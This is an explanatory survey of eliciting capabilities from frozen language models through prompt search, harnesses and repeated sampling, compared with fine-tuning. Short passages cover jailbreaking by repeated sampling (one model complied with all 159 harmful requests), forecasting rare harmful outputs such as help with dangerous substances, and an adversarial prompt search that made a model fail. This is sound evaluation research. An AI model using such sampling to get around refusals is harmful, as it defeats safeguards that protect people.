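# Eliciting what a fixed language model can do: search over prompts and procedures compared with changing the weights

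## What a fixed model is and what it means to elicit a capability

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers adjust during training and normally leave alone afterwards. A model whose weights no longer change is called frozen. A frozen model can still score very differently on the same test, because its score also depends on the instructions it receives, the number of answers sampled from it and the software around it.

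Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. One way is to search, trying many inputs and procedures on the frozen model and keeping what works. The other is to change the weights by further training. How much search alone can elicit matters to people who build on models they cannot retrain, and to people who test models for dangerous abilities, since a user who searches longer than the tester may get a different result.

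### From weights to text

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Given a piece of text, a model of this kind puts it through a long series of multiplications and additions involving the weights, and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To get a longer text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

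P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Fixed weights and a fixed prompt determine a distribution over all possible answers rather than a single answer, and sampling means drawing from that distribution.

A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draws spread across the possible tokens. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Suppose three one-token answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1 they come up at those rates. At T = 0.5 the rates become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token. If the right answer is the one at 30%, temperature 0 gives a wrong answer on every run, while ten draws at temperature 1 include the right one 97% of the time, though something still has to pick it out. A participant in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*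 complained that some widely shared demonstrations of GPT-3's stupidity were wrong answers of this kind, produced at temperature 0.

The distribution depends on how the model was trained. Developers first train a base model, which only learns to predict text. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described its output as a distribution over the ways any person might continue the prompt. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a French sentence, its most common failure was to write another French sentence, which could plausibly follow the first. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, added that the training text comes from writers with all levels of knowledge, so predicting it well sometimes means giving the wrong answer a writer would have given.

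Post-training reduces this problem. Developers train the base model further on examples of requests with good responses, and then with reinforcement learning, until it reliably responds to a question by attempting to answer it. Nearly every model the public uses has been post-trained.

### What surrounds the model, and what changes it

The prompt is the text the model receives. For a task with many steps, a program called the harness, or scaffold, writes the prompts, runs the tools, and controls what is kept from earlier steps and when the run ends. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as a stateful program that wraps a model and determines what context the model receives at each step.

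The harness can greatly affect a fixed model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, and it scores how efficiently a player works them out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a minimal harness that carries forward only the notes the model writes. The same weights reached 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Reasoning effort made less difference with the second harness. Across six levels of effort, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the minimal harness.

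Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA both come up repeatedly in the comparison with search. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on examples of a task with the desired outputs, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Brown and colleagues (2020). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It leaves the original weights in place and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, thin matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 numbers, against nearly 17 million in the original. LoRA counts here as a weight change because the added product changes what the model computes, even though the original weights stay the same.

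Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts at problems, without example answers to copy. The training program samples several attempts at a problem and checks each with a verifier, such as a comparison with the known result or a set of tests for code. It then adjusts the weights to make passing attempts more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. RLVR already involves some search, since it can only reward attempts that the model has sampled.

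### How the question arose

Before GPT-3, the usual way to apply a language model to a task was to fine-tune it. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the task in the prompt, as an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one solved example (one-shot), or an instruction with typically ten to a hundred solved examples (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat that of every fine-tuned model that also answered without looking anything up. On other tasks, including some reading comprehension, few-shot prompting did poorly.

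Gwern Branwen, a writer who spent part of mid-2020 getting poems and parodies out of GPT-3, thought those poor results did not show the limits of what the model could do. His rule was that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A success shows that some prompt works, but after a failure another prompt might still work. The rule holds, though a success has to be checked against luck, since ten blind guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time.

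Reynolds and McDonell suspected that solved examples mostly tell the model which already learned task to perform, and teach it little. To test this, they had GPT-3 translate French into English and measured BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. With a model of probably 13 billion weights, their reproduction of OpenAI's zero-shot prompt scored 18.7, and adding ten solved examples raised that to 27.9. A bare template with the two language names and colons scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to it lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model took the example for part of a continuing story. These results cover only one language pair, and on a smaller model the bare template scored slightly lower than the prompt with ten examples. OpenAI's own figure for 64 examples, 38.3, was higher than anything Reynolds and McDonell obtained. Still, a few minutes of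 rewording produced most of the improvement that had looked like learning from examples.

A year later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made prompting famous with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning before each answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9% for Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, and from 15.6% to 46.9% for GPT-3. The best earlier result, from a fine-tuned model, was 55%.

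Wei and colleagues also tested why written reasoning helped, using a third model, LaMDA, whose score rose from 6.5% to 14.3% with it. LaMDA scored 6.4% when it printed a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when it gave the reasoning after the answer. So extra tokens alone did not help, and neither did a reminder of relevant facts. The model had to write the intermediate steps first so that the answer could build on them.

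Soon afterwards, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that the examples were not necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%.

Developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought without being prompted, so a behavior that once depended on the prompt now comes from the weights. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) credits RLVR with producing these "reasoning models". According to Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

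That makes the old before-and-after comparison hard to repeat. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model whose reasoning mode can be switched off, on 398 competition mathematics questions. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 2.7 points over asking for only the final answer. It gained 16.0 points over a baseline in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens. The gains differed because the model, when told to show no working, still gave long answers to 79% of the questions.

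### What "can do" means

A little notation keeps the two ingredients apart. Write w for the weights and h for the whole procedure around them: prompt, temperature, number of samples, harness. Performance is then

J(w, h) = E[ r(x, τ) ]

where x is a task drawn from the kind being tested, τ is the rollout (one complete attempt) that h produces with weights w, and r is the verifier's score for it. The E stands for the average over tasks and over the randomness of sampling. Lee and colleagues state their own aim in nearly this form: hold the model fixed and find the harness with the highest expected reward. *AutoDesign* (2026) has the same objective for programs that produce designs. Training holds h still and moves w. Nothing prevents moving both, and *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) does so.

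"What the model can do" is then the highest J that any allowed procedure reaches:

C(w) = max J(w, h), over all h in a search space H that cost no more than a budget B

The elicitation gap of a test is C(w) minus the score the test obtained. Both C(w) and the gap are defined only for a specified search space, budget and verifier.

The effect of the search space is the easiest to see. MultiArith is a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. Wei and colleagues, Kojima, and *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) all report scores on it for the same version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002.

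| Procedure | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7% | Kojima |
| Solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | Wei and colleagues |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% | *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | Kojima |
| Best phrase found by automatic search | 82.0% | *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 91.7% | Wei and colleagues |

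The best known score is 82.0% if H contains only phrases to add to the question, and 91.7% if it also contains worked examples. The test conditions may have differed slightly between the papers, but not by enough to explain a spread of 74 points.

A search space can also be too permissive. Wei and colleagues tried passing the sums in the model's reasoning to an external calculator. On another set of word problems, this raised the score of UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, from 19.1% to 42.7%, but the gain arguably reflects the calculator's arithmetic rather than the model's. In the extreme case, h contains a table of the answers, or a stronger model, and J is no longer informative about w. Human effort raises the same problem. nost observed that once a person has spent a week tuning a prompt, the test is of the human and the machine together.

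A search budget can be measured in different units, for example rollouts, tokens, money or researchers' time. One of the methods compared in *HERO* (2026), a study of program generation, searches over prompts, memory, sequences of calls and self-checking, and stops after a set number of rollouts. A larger budget or a wider search space cannot lower C(w).

Changing the verifier can raise or lower the measured figure. Ariel and colleagues scored their models' answers twice, once requiring the specified format and once accepting correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters agreed that 98.1% of the answers accepted only by the lenient rule were correct, so the strict rule had been marking correct answers as wrong. A verifier may also be part of the procedure. Sampling a hundred answers helps a user only if there is a way to identify a correct one, so pass@k, the share of problems where at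 least one of k attempts is correct, can be much higher than the success rate users get in practice.

A search can also overstate J for the prompt it selects, because J is an average over all tasks of a kind and the search estimates it from a limited set. On 100 questions, the measured accuracy of a prompt whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If a search tries fifty such prompts and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 11 points above the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the test questions out of the search and score the winners on them only at the end.

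### Three claims to keep apart

Enthusiasm for elicitation tends to run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that a score from a single prompt is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Wei and colleagues drew this conclusion from their own results. In the notation, J(w, h) ≤ C(w) for every h in the search space, by the definition of a maximum. The size of the gap is an open question, and it depends partly on who writes the prompt. In a preliminary trial by the same group, two of the researchers failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one with which the model solved the task perfectly.

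A stronger claim is that, for a comparable budget, the best procedure on the old weights often does as well as a standard procedure on newly trained ones. The usual example is *GEPA* (2025), a method in which a language model reviews failed attempts and rewrites the prompts. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, GEPA reached 38.61% after 678 rollouts, while GRPO, which changes the weights, reached 35.88% after 24,000. GEPA outperformed GRPO on every benchmark in the paper except competition mathematics.

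An older comparison, by contrast, favors fine-tuning. On most tasks in the GPT-3 paper, nost noted, few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller. But nobody had searched hard for GPT-3's prompts, so this is evidence against casual prompting more than against search. A fair comparison would also apply search to the fine-tuned model.

The strongest claim is that search, not the weights, sets the practical limit on what a model can do. This implies that after a thorough search, further training adds little noticeable improvement. Lee and colleagues offer some support, citing earlier work in which changing the harness around a fixed model made a sixfold difference on one benchmark.

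Wei and colleagues' results by model size are harder to reconcile with it. The same eight examples that added 39 points for the largest PaLM lowered the score of the version with 8 billion weights from 4.9% to 4.1%. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give evidence both for and against it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a better harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the minimal harness on a different set of games. If the two sets are roughly equal in difficulty, the new weights scored higher in the minimal harness than the old weights did in the better one.

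## How far one score moves with the wording of the prompt

A score from one prompt is a lower bound on what a model can do, and it is of little use unless the tester knows roughly how far the model's ability exceeds it. The simplest way to find out is to change the prompt while keeping the task the same. With the models of 2023, even trivial changes to the prompt sometimes moved the score across most of the scale.

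### Layout and paraphrase in older models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts. Their rules generate equivalent formats, for example by capitalizing the word "Passage", replacing the colon after it or moving the answer to a new line. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and tested them on open models (several sizes of LLaMA-2 and two versions of Falcon). The median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 model. GPT-3.5, which they tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

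No format was good for every model. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time.

Sclar and colleagues kept the solved examples and their order fixed, because earlier work had found that these also affect results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews that work and lists some of the causes. A model tends to favor the answer that occurs most often among the examples and the one that occurs last, so moving an example to the end can change the output.

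In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each task's instruction, checked the paraphrases by hand, and kept about 240 per task for a set of simple word puzzles and 175 per task for harder reasoning problems. Including a third set of paraphrases, written by people, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in a request for a word without a certain letter lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger one's by 46.

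On a rhyming task, a Falcon model with 7 billion weights averaged 17% across all 240 paraphrases and scored 74% on the best one. Luck accounts for a small part of that difference, because each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions. If every paraphrase had a true accuracy of 17%, the best score would still be about 28%.

### Has the spread shrunk?

It probably has for strong models and clean rewordings. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They tested several open models and two leading models of late 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the drop, in points, from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind.

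| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos still hurt every model's performance, and a single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Paraphrasing had little effect on any model except GPT-5. The comparison with 2023 makes the newer models look somewhat more robust than they are, because Romanou and colleagues used only three kinds of rewording, while Mizrahi and colleagues used hundreds of paraphrases, and the gap between the best and worst scores grows with the number of variants tried. But Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity may be random variation between runs.

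GPT-5 looks much steadier in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with no extra prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. Scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within 2 points across the three conditions. But the leading models got 97% to 99% of the questions right, so a prompt could improve their scores very little.

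Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that this is the general pattern and that sensitivity fades as a model masters a task. They ran nine open models on six datasets under 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, different examples, stray characters and temperature changes, and counted how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the models did so on 81% to 94% of the items. If errors at that rate had been independent, the figure would have been only 33% to 54%. Across all models and datasets, accuracy explained 92% of the variation in consistency. If that also holds for closed models, which the study left out, a new model's answers will vary more on hard benchmarks, where people most want to know its limits, than on old ones.

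A larger model is not necessarily less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts ranged from 2.8 points for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 91.6 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion. A gap of 91.6 points means that the worst prompt scored below 9%, when guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably could not find an answer in what the model wrote.

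### How much of it is the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think problems of this sort explain most of the reported sensitivity. Many benchmarks never let the model write an answer. Instead, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and count the highest as its choice. If the model would have begun its answer with "The correct option is", all the bare options may get low probabilities, and small differences in format can decide which is highest. Other benchmarks take a written answer but accept it in only one form.

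Hua and colleagues tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. They then had the model write its answers and had a second language model judge whether each one matched the correct answer. The standard deviation fell to half a point, and accuracy averaged 90%. The ranking of the four open models, which had varied a good deal between templates, became nearly constant.

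This greatly weakens the older results, because Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability scoring, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact string match on two of their three benchmarks. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that rephrasing the answer options still shifts probability-based scores, even in open models with 70 to 120 billion weights.

But the objection holds better for averages than for individual answers. Human raters checked one model's answers under all 12 templates, using a sample of 50 questions from each of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So on nearly half of the sampled GPQA questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. Some of that variation is guessing among four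 options. The average hardly moved because each template lost some questions and gained others. Sadrieh found much the same in four other models. No template was consistently best or worst, and the fit between a particular phrasing and a particular question accounted for 54% of the variability per question.

A prompt can also raise a score by improving the format of a model's answers or their substance. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic prompt search on two recent models. On 250 competition mathematics problems, the prompts it found raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. Only the outputs, not the scores, show that DeepSeek's gain came mainly from finishing its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, while Qwen's came from getting more problems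 right.

Using a language model as the judge adds another prompt, whose wording can also matter. It seems to matter little when the judge only compares an answer with a known solution, since Hua and colleagues got almost identical scores from two different judges. It matters more when the judge has to assess quality. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions and found that the ranking of four similar models changed in 36% of them. There is also no obvious recipe for a good judging prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined six features of judging prompts, including length and choice of verb, and found that none predicted how well different judges agreed.

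### Honey, the Nile and a lost answer

The largest fall in accuracy comes from a test in *GEPA* that reversed the usual goal of its prompt optimizer. The optimizer looked for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, without contradicting the task or leaving out anything the model needed. The search used problems from 2022 to 2024 and produced an instruction padded with trivia: honey never spoils, the Nile is over 6,650 kilometers long, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. On the 30 problems from 2025, with five attempts at each, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

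The clean prompt and the one padded with trivia both told the model to end with its answer in a set format, with `<final answer>` as a placeholder for the number. With the trivia added, most responses ended with the placeholder itself instead of a number. The researchers attribute this to the combination of irrelevant detail and a strict format, since the same format caused no such trouble in the clean prompt.

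The 10% is close to useless as a measurement of mathematical ability, because most responses had a placeholder where the scorer looked for a number, and the solutions above it may have been correct. The trivia may also have made the mathematics worse, but someone would have to grade the worked solutions to find out. If the model still solved 76% of the problems, about 87% of its responses must have ended in the placeholder to bring the score down to 10%. "Most" could mean 87%, but if it meant 60%, only a quarter of the remaining responses were correct and the reasoning had suffered too.

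The fall doesn't lower the best score the model can reach, because the clean prompt is still available. *Promptception* (2025) reports a more obvious case, in which telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student cut its accuracy by 40% on MMMU-Pro, a test with images and college-level questions. That drop isn't evidence about what Gemini knows. But for a company whose software reads the last line of each response, a missing number is a real failure, whatever the model worked out beforehand.

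### The mean, the maximum and a second measurement

An unlucky choice of prompt can make a model's score too low. The natural remedy is to try several prompts, but the best prompt's score then tends to be too high. An example with invented numbers shows both errors. A tester writes ten prompts and tries each on the same 100 questions, then tries them all again on 1,000 new questions to estimate their true scores more accurately.

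| Prompt | First 100 questions | 1,000 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 59% |
| B | 52% | 56% |
| C | 61% | 62% |
| D | 76% | 69% |
| E | 65% | 62% |
| F | 60% | 63% |
| G | 55% | 57% |
| H | 68% | 70% |
| I | 63% | 61% |
| J | 62% | 61% |

The mean is 62% both times, a fair guess at what someone gets from a prompt written without searching. A tester who had stopped after prompt A would have reported 58%, 11 points below what the same model achieves with D. Reporting the maximum gives 76%, which is 7 points too high. D is a good prompt that also happened to suit the first 100 questions, and picking the top score selects for both. The figure to report is D's 69% on the fresh questions. H scores 70% there, but switching to H would mean picking a maximum again, so H would need new questions of its own.

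Giummarra and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the excess. If k prompts are all really no better than the starting prompt, the best of them will still appear to gain about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. More questions shrink the excess and more prompts increase it, though only slowly. The formula treats the prompts as independent, and it runs somewhat high when k is small.

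They compared the formula with their own searches. One method, which edits a page of advice placed in the prompt, made 20 attempts on 50 mathematics problems and appeared to gain 6.0 points. The formula puts the excess from luck alone at 8.3 points. In a simulation that randomly flipped the sign of each difference, so that no prompt was truly better, the best of 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. On fresh problems, the method's gain was 0.4 points. DeepSeek's improvement on mathematics also looked like 6.0 points during the search, but that search tried only three candidates on 100 problems, where luck alone would rarely give more than 4.9 points. Most of DeepSeek's gain remained on fresh problems.

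### Estimating the whole distribution

Trying a hundred prompts on every question costs a hundred times as much as trying one. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues propose, estimates all hundred scores from a small sample of the possible combinations. It spreads the sample evenly, so that every prompt template meets about the same number of questions and every question meets about the same number of templates. It then fits a model borrowed from the statistics of school exams:

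P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ stands for how helpful the template is and β for how hard the question is. With a template of θ = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance with β = 2. Every template's results help to estimate how hard the questions are, so a template that happened to be tested on hard ones isn't scored lower for it. PromptEval uses the actual results where it has them, fills in the rest with predictions, and averages them to score each template. Better versions also use a numerical description of the template's text, so that results from one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

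On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, the method from Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompt templates with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what an unpracticed user gets and the 95% quantile as what an expert at writing prompts could reach. The extremes are the hardest to estimate and need larger samples. In their full data for 15 open models, the best and worst templates were usually about 10 points apart within a single subject, but the differences were small over the whole test.

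The formula has no term for a template that suits some questions and not others, an effect Sadrieh found to be large. This omission affects estimates of a template's average score less than it would affect predictions of single answers, and the estimates came close to the true distributions when Polo and colleagues checked them against complete results. A more serious limit for elicitation is that PromptEval covers only the templates it is given. If none of the hundred templates includes an instruction to reason before answering, even the 95% quantile leaves out any gain from that instruction.

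## Drawing many samples and choosing among them

Sampling again with the same prompt is often an easier way to get a different answer from a frozen model than rewording the prompt. With repeated sampling, a model that usually fails at a task can still be useful if a person or an automated check can recognize its occasional successes.

### At least one success in k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For that problem,

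pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will solve it at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

In practice p is unknown, and testers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

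1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups. Of these, 56 contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 78%.

Putting c/n into the first formula instead, which here gives 67%, produces estimates that are too low on average. For the problem with a 2% success rate and 200 samples, they average about 80% when the true value is 87%. The proper estimator is right on average, but it is noisy when n is close to k. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends setting n to two to four times k. On a benchmark of 974 programming problems, this kept the worst-case margin of error to 2 points.

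Chen and colleagues used the estimator on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on k. For a smaller version of the model, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, because variety among samples only helps when there are several.

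Post-training can reduce that variety even at a fixed temperature. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, compares the answers two versions of GPT-3 gave when asked for a random number. The older version gave varied answers. The newer one, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, almost always answered 63, and otherwise usually 66. Rewording the request made it settle on a different number. With a model like that, trying one new prompt may add more variety than drawing a hundred more samples from the old one.

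### Why coverage keeps growing

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k, which they call coverage, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models are old now, but the size of the gains drew a lot of attention to repeated sampling.

| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
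| Pythia-160M, competition-style mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

The software bugs come from SWE-bench Lite, where the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. With five attempts per bug, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 with one attempt per bug.

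None of the Pythia models solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts. This result doesn't show whether a model would never solve a problem or would solve it once in 50,000 attempts.

In many of these experiments the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small, followed a power law in k. That is, each doubling of k shrank it by about the same factor. This is odd, because on any single problem the chance of total failure, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose the success probabilities in a test lie evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

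∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

so 10 attempts leave about 9% of the problems unsolved and 100 attempts leave about 1%. The easy problems fall almost at once, and progress after that depends on how many very hard ones remain. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the curve falls as k^(−b) when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only then.

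They checked this on mathematics problems and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had not followed a power law. It complied with all 159 harmful requests within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases to slow the curve.

The explanation also gives a better way to predict coverage at values of k too large to test. Earlier work fitted a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) object that the points all come from the same samples and that the power law may only hold at large k. They instead estimate the distribution of success probabilities and use most of the samples on the hardest problems. With 10,000 samples in total, their predictions were much closer than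 those of the older methods to curves measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

This forecasting method assumes that the model has some chance of solving every problem, so the forecast success rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. It also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply when a harness shows the model why its last attempt failed. Pass@k describes the model only with its current weights. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training.

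### When a guess counts as a solution

Given enough attempts, random guessing can succeed even on questions that aren't multiple choice. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that makes 1,024 independent random guesses in this range has about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once (1 − 0.999^1,024).

This problem is worse when there are fewer possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model's coverage reached 100% within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would reach 97% within 100 attempts.

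One proposed metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem on half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while the second stays at 50%, so the first looks far better. Cover@0.8 reverses the order, giving the first model 0% and the second 50%.

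The two measures are closely related, since

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1,024, more than 99% of the weight in this average falls on success rates below 0.5%, so pass@1,024 mostly measures how many problems the model solves at least very occasionally. Dragoi and colleagues' starting model solved 15% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four fifths of the time, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem.

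Guessing matters much less for computer programs and formal proofs, where a random answer has almost no chance of passing. Even for numerical problems, guessing may not explain most correct answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that more than 90% were sound. But only 15 of the 105 came from problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, where guessing matters most.

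Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256, so measuring pass@k at a single value of k gives little information. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore reports it at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

### Forecasting outputs that no test has produced

Rare outputs also matter when they are unwanted. A developer may try a few hundred requests before releasing a model, and users may then send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test what the model will produce over the much larger number of requests.

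The method first estimates, for each request, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. This probability can be well above zero even if no sampled answer has shown the behavior. When the target is one specific text, the method computes its probability directly from the model instead of sampling thousands of times. It then measures how the highest probability in a set of requests grows with the size of the set.

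They find that −ln p, where p is that highest probability, tends to shrink by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the most dangerous of 100 requests (p = 0.005%) and 7 for the most dangerous of 1,000 (p = 0.09%). Each tenfold increase multiplies −ln p by 0.7, so the forecast is 4.9 for 10,000 requests (p = 0.7%) and 3.4 for 100,000 (p = 3%). A developer who had tested only the first 1,000 requests might have seen no example of the behavior.

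In tests on requests for help with dangerous substances, forecasts extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Low forecasts are the worse error here because they make a model look safer than it is.

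This is quite useful for elicitation because it estimates what a much longer search over prompts would find without having to run it. But the estimate only covers more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and simulated user requests from the same source, and a person who studies each refusal and adapts the next request could do better than the forecast. The line is also fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test, so one unusual request can shift it.

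### Picking out the right answer

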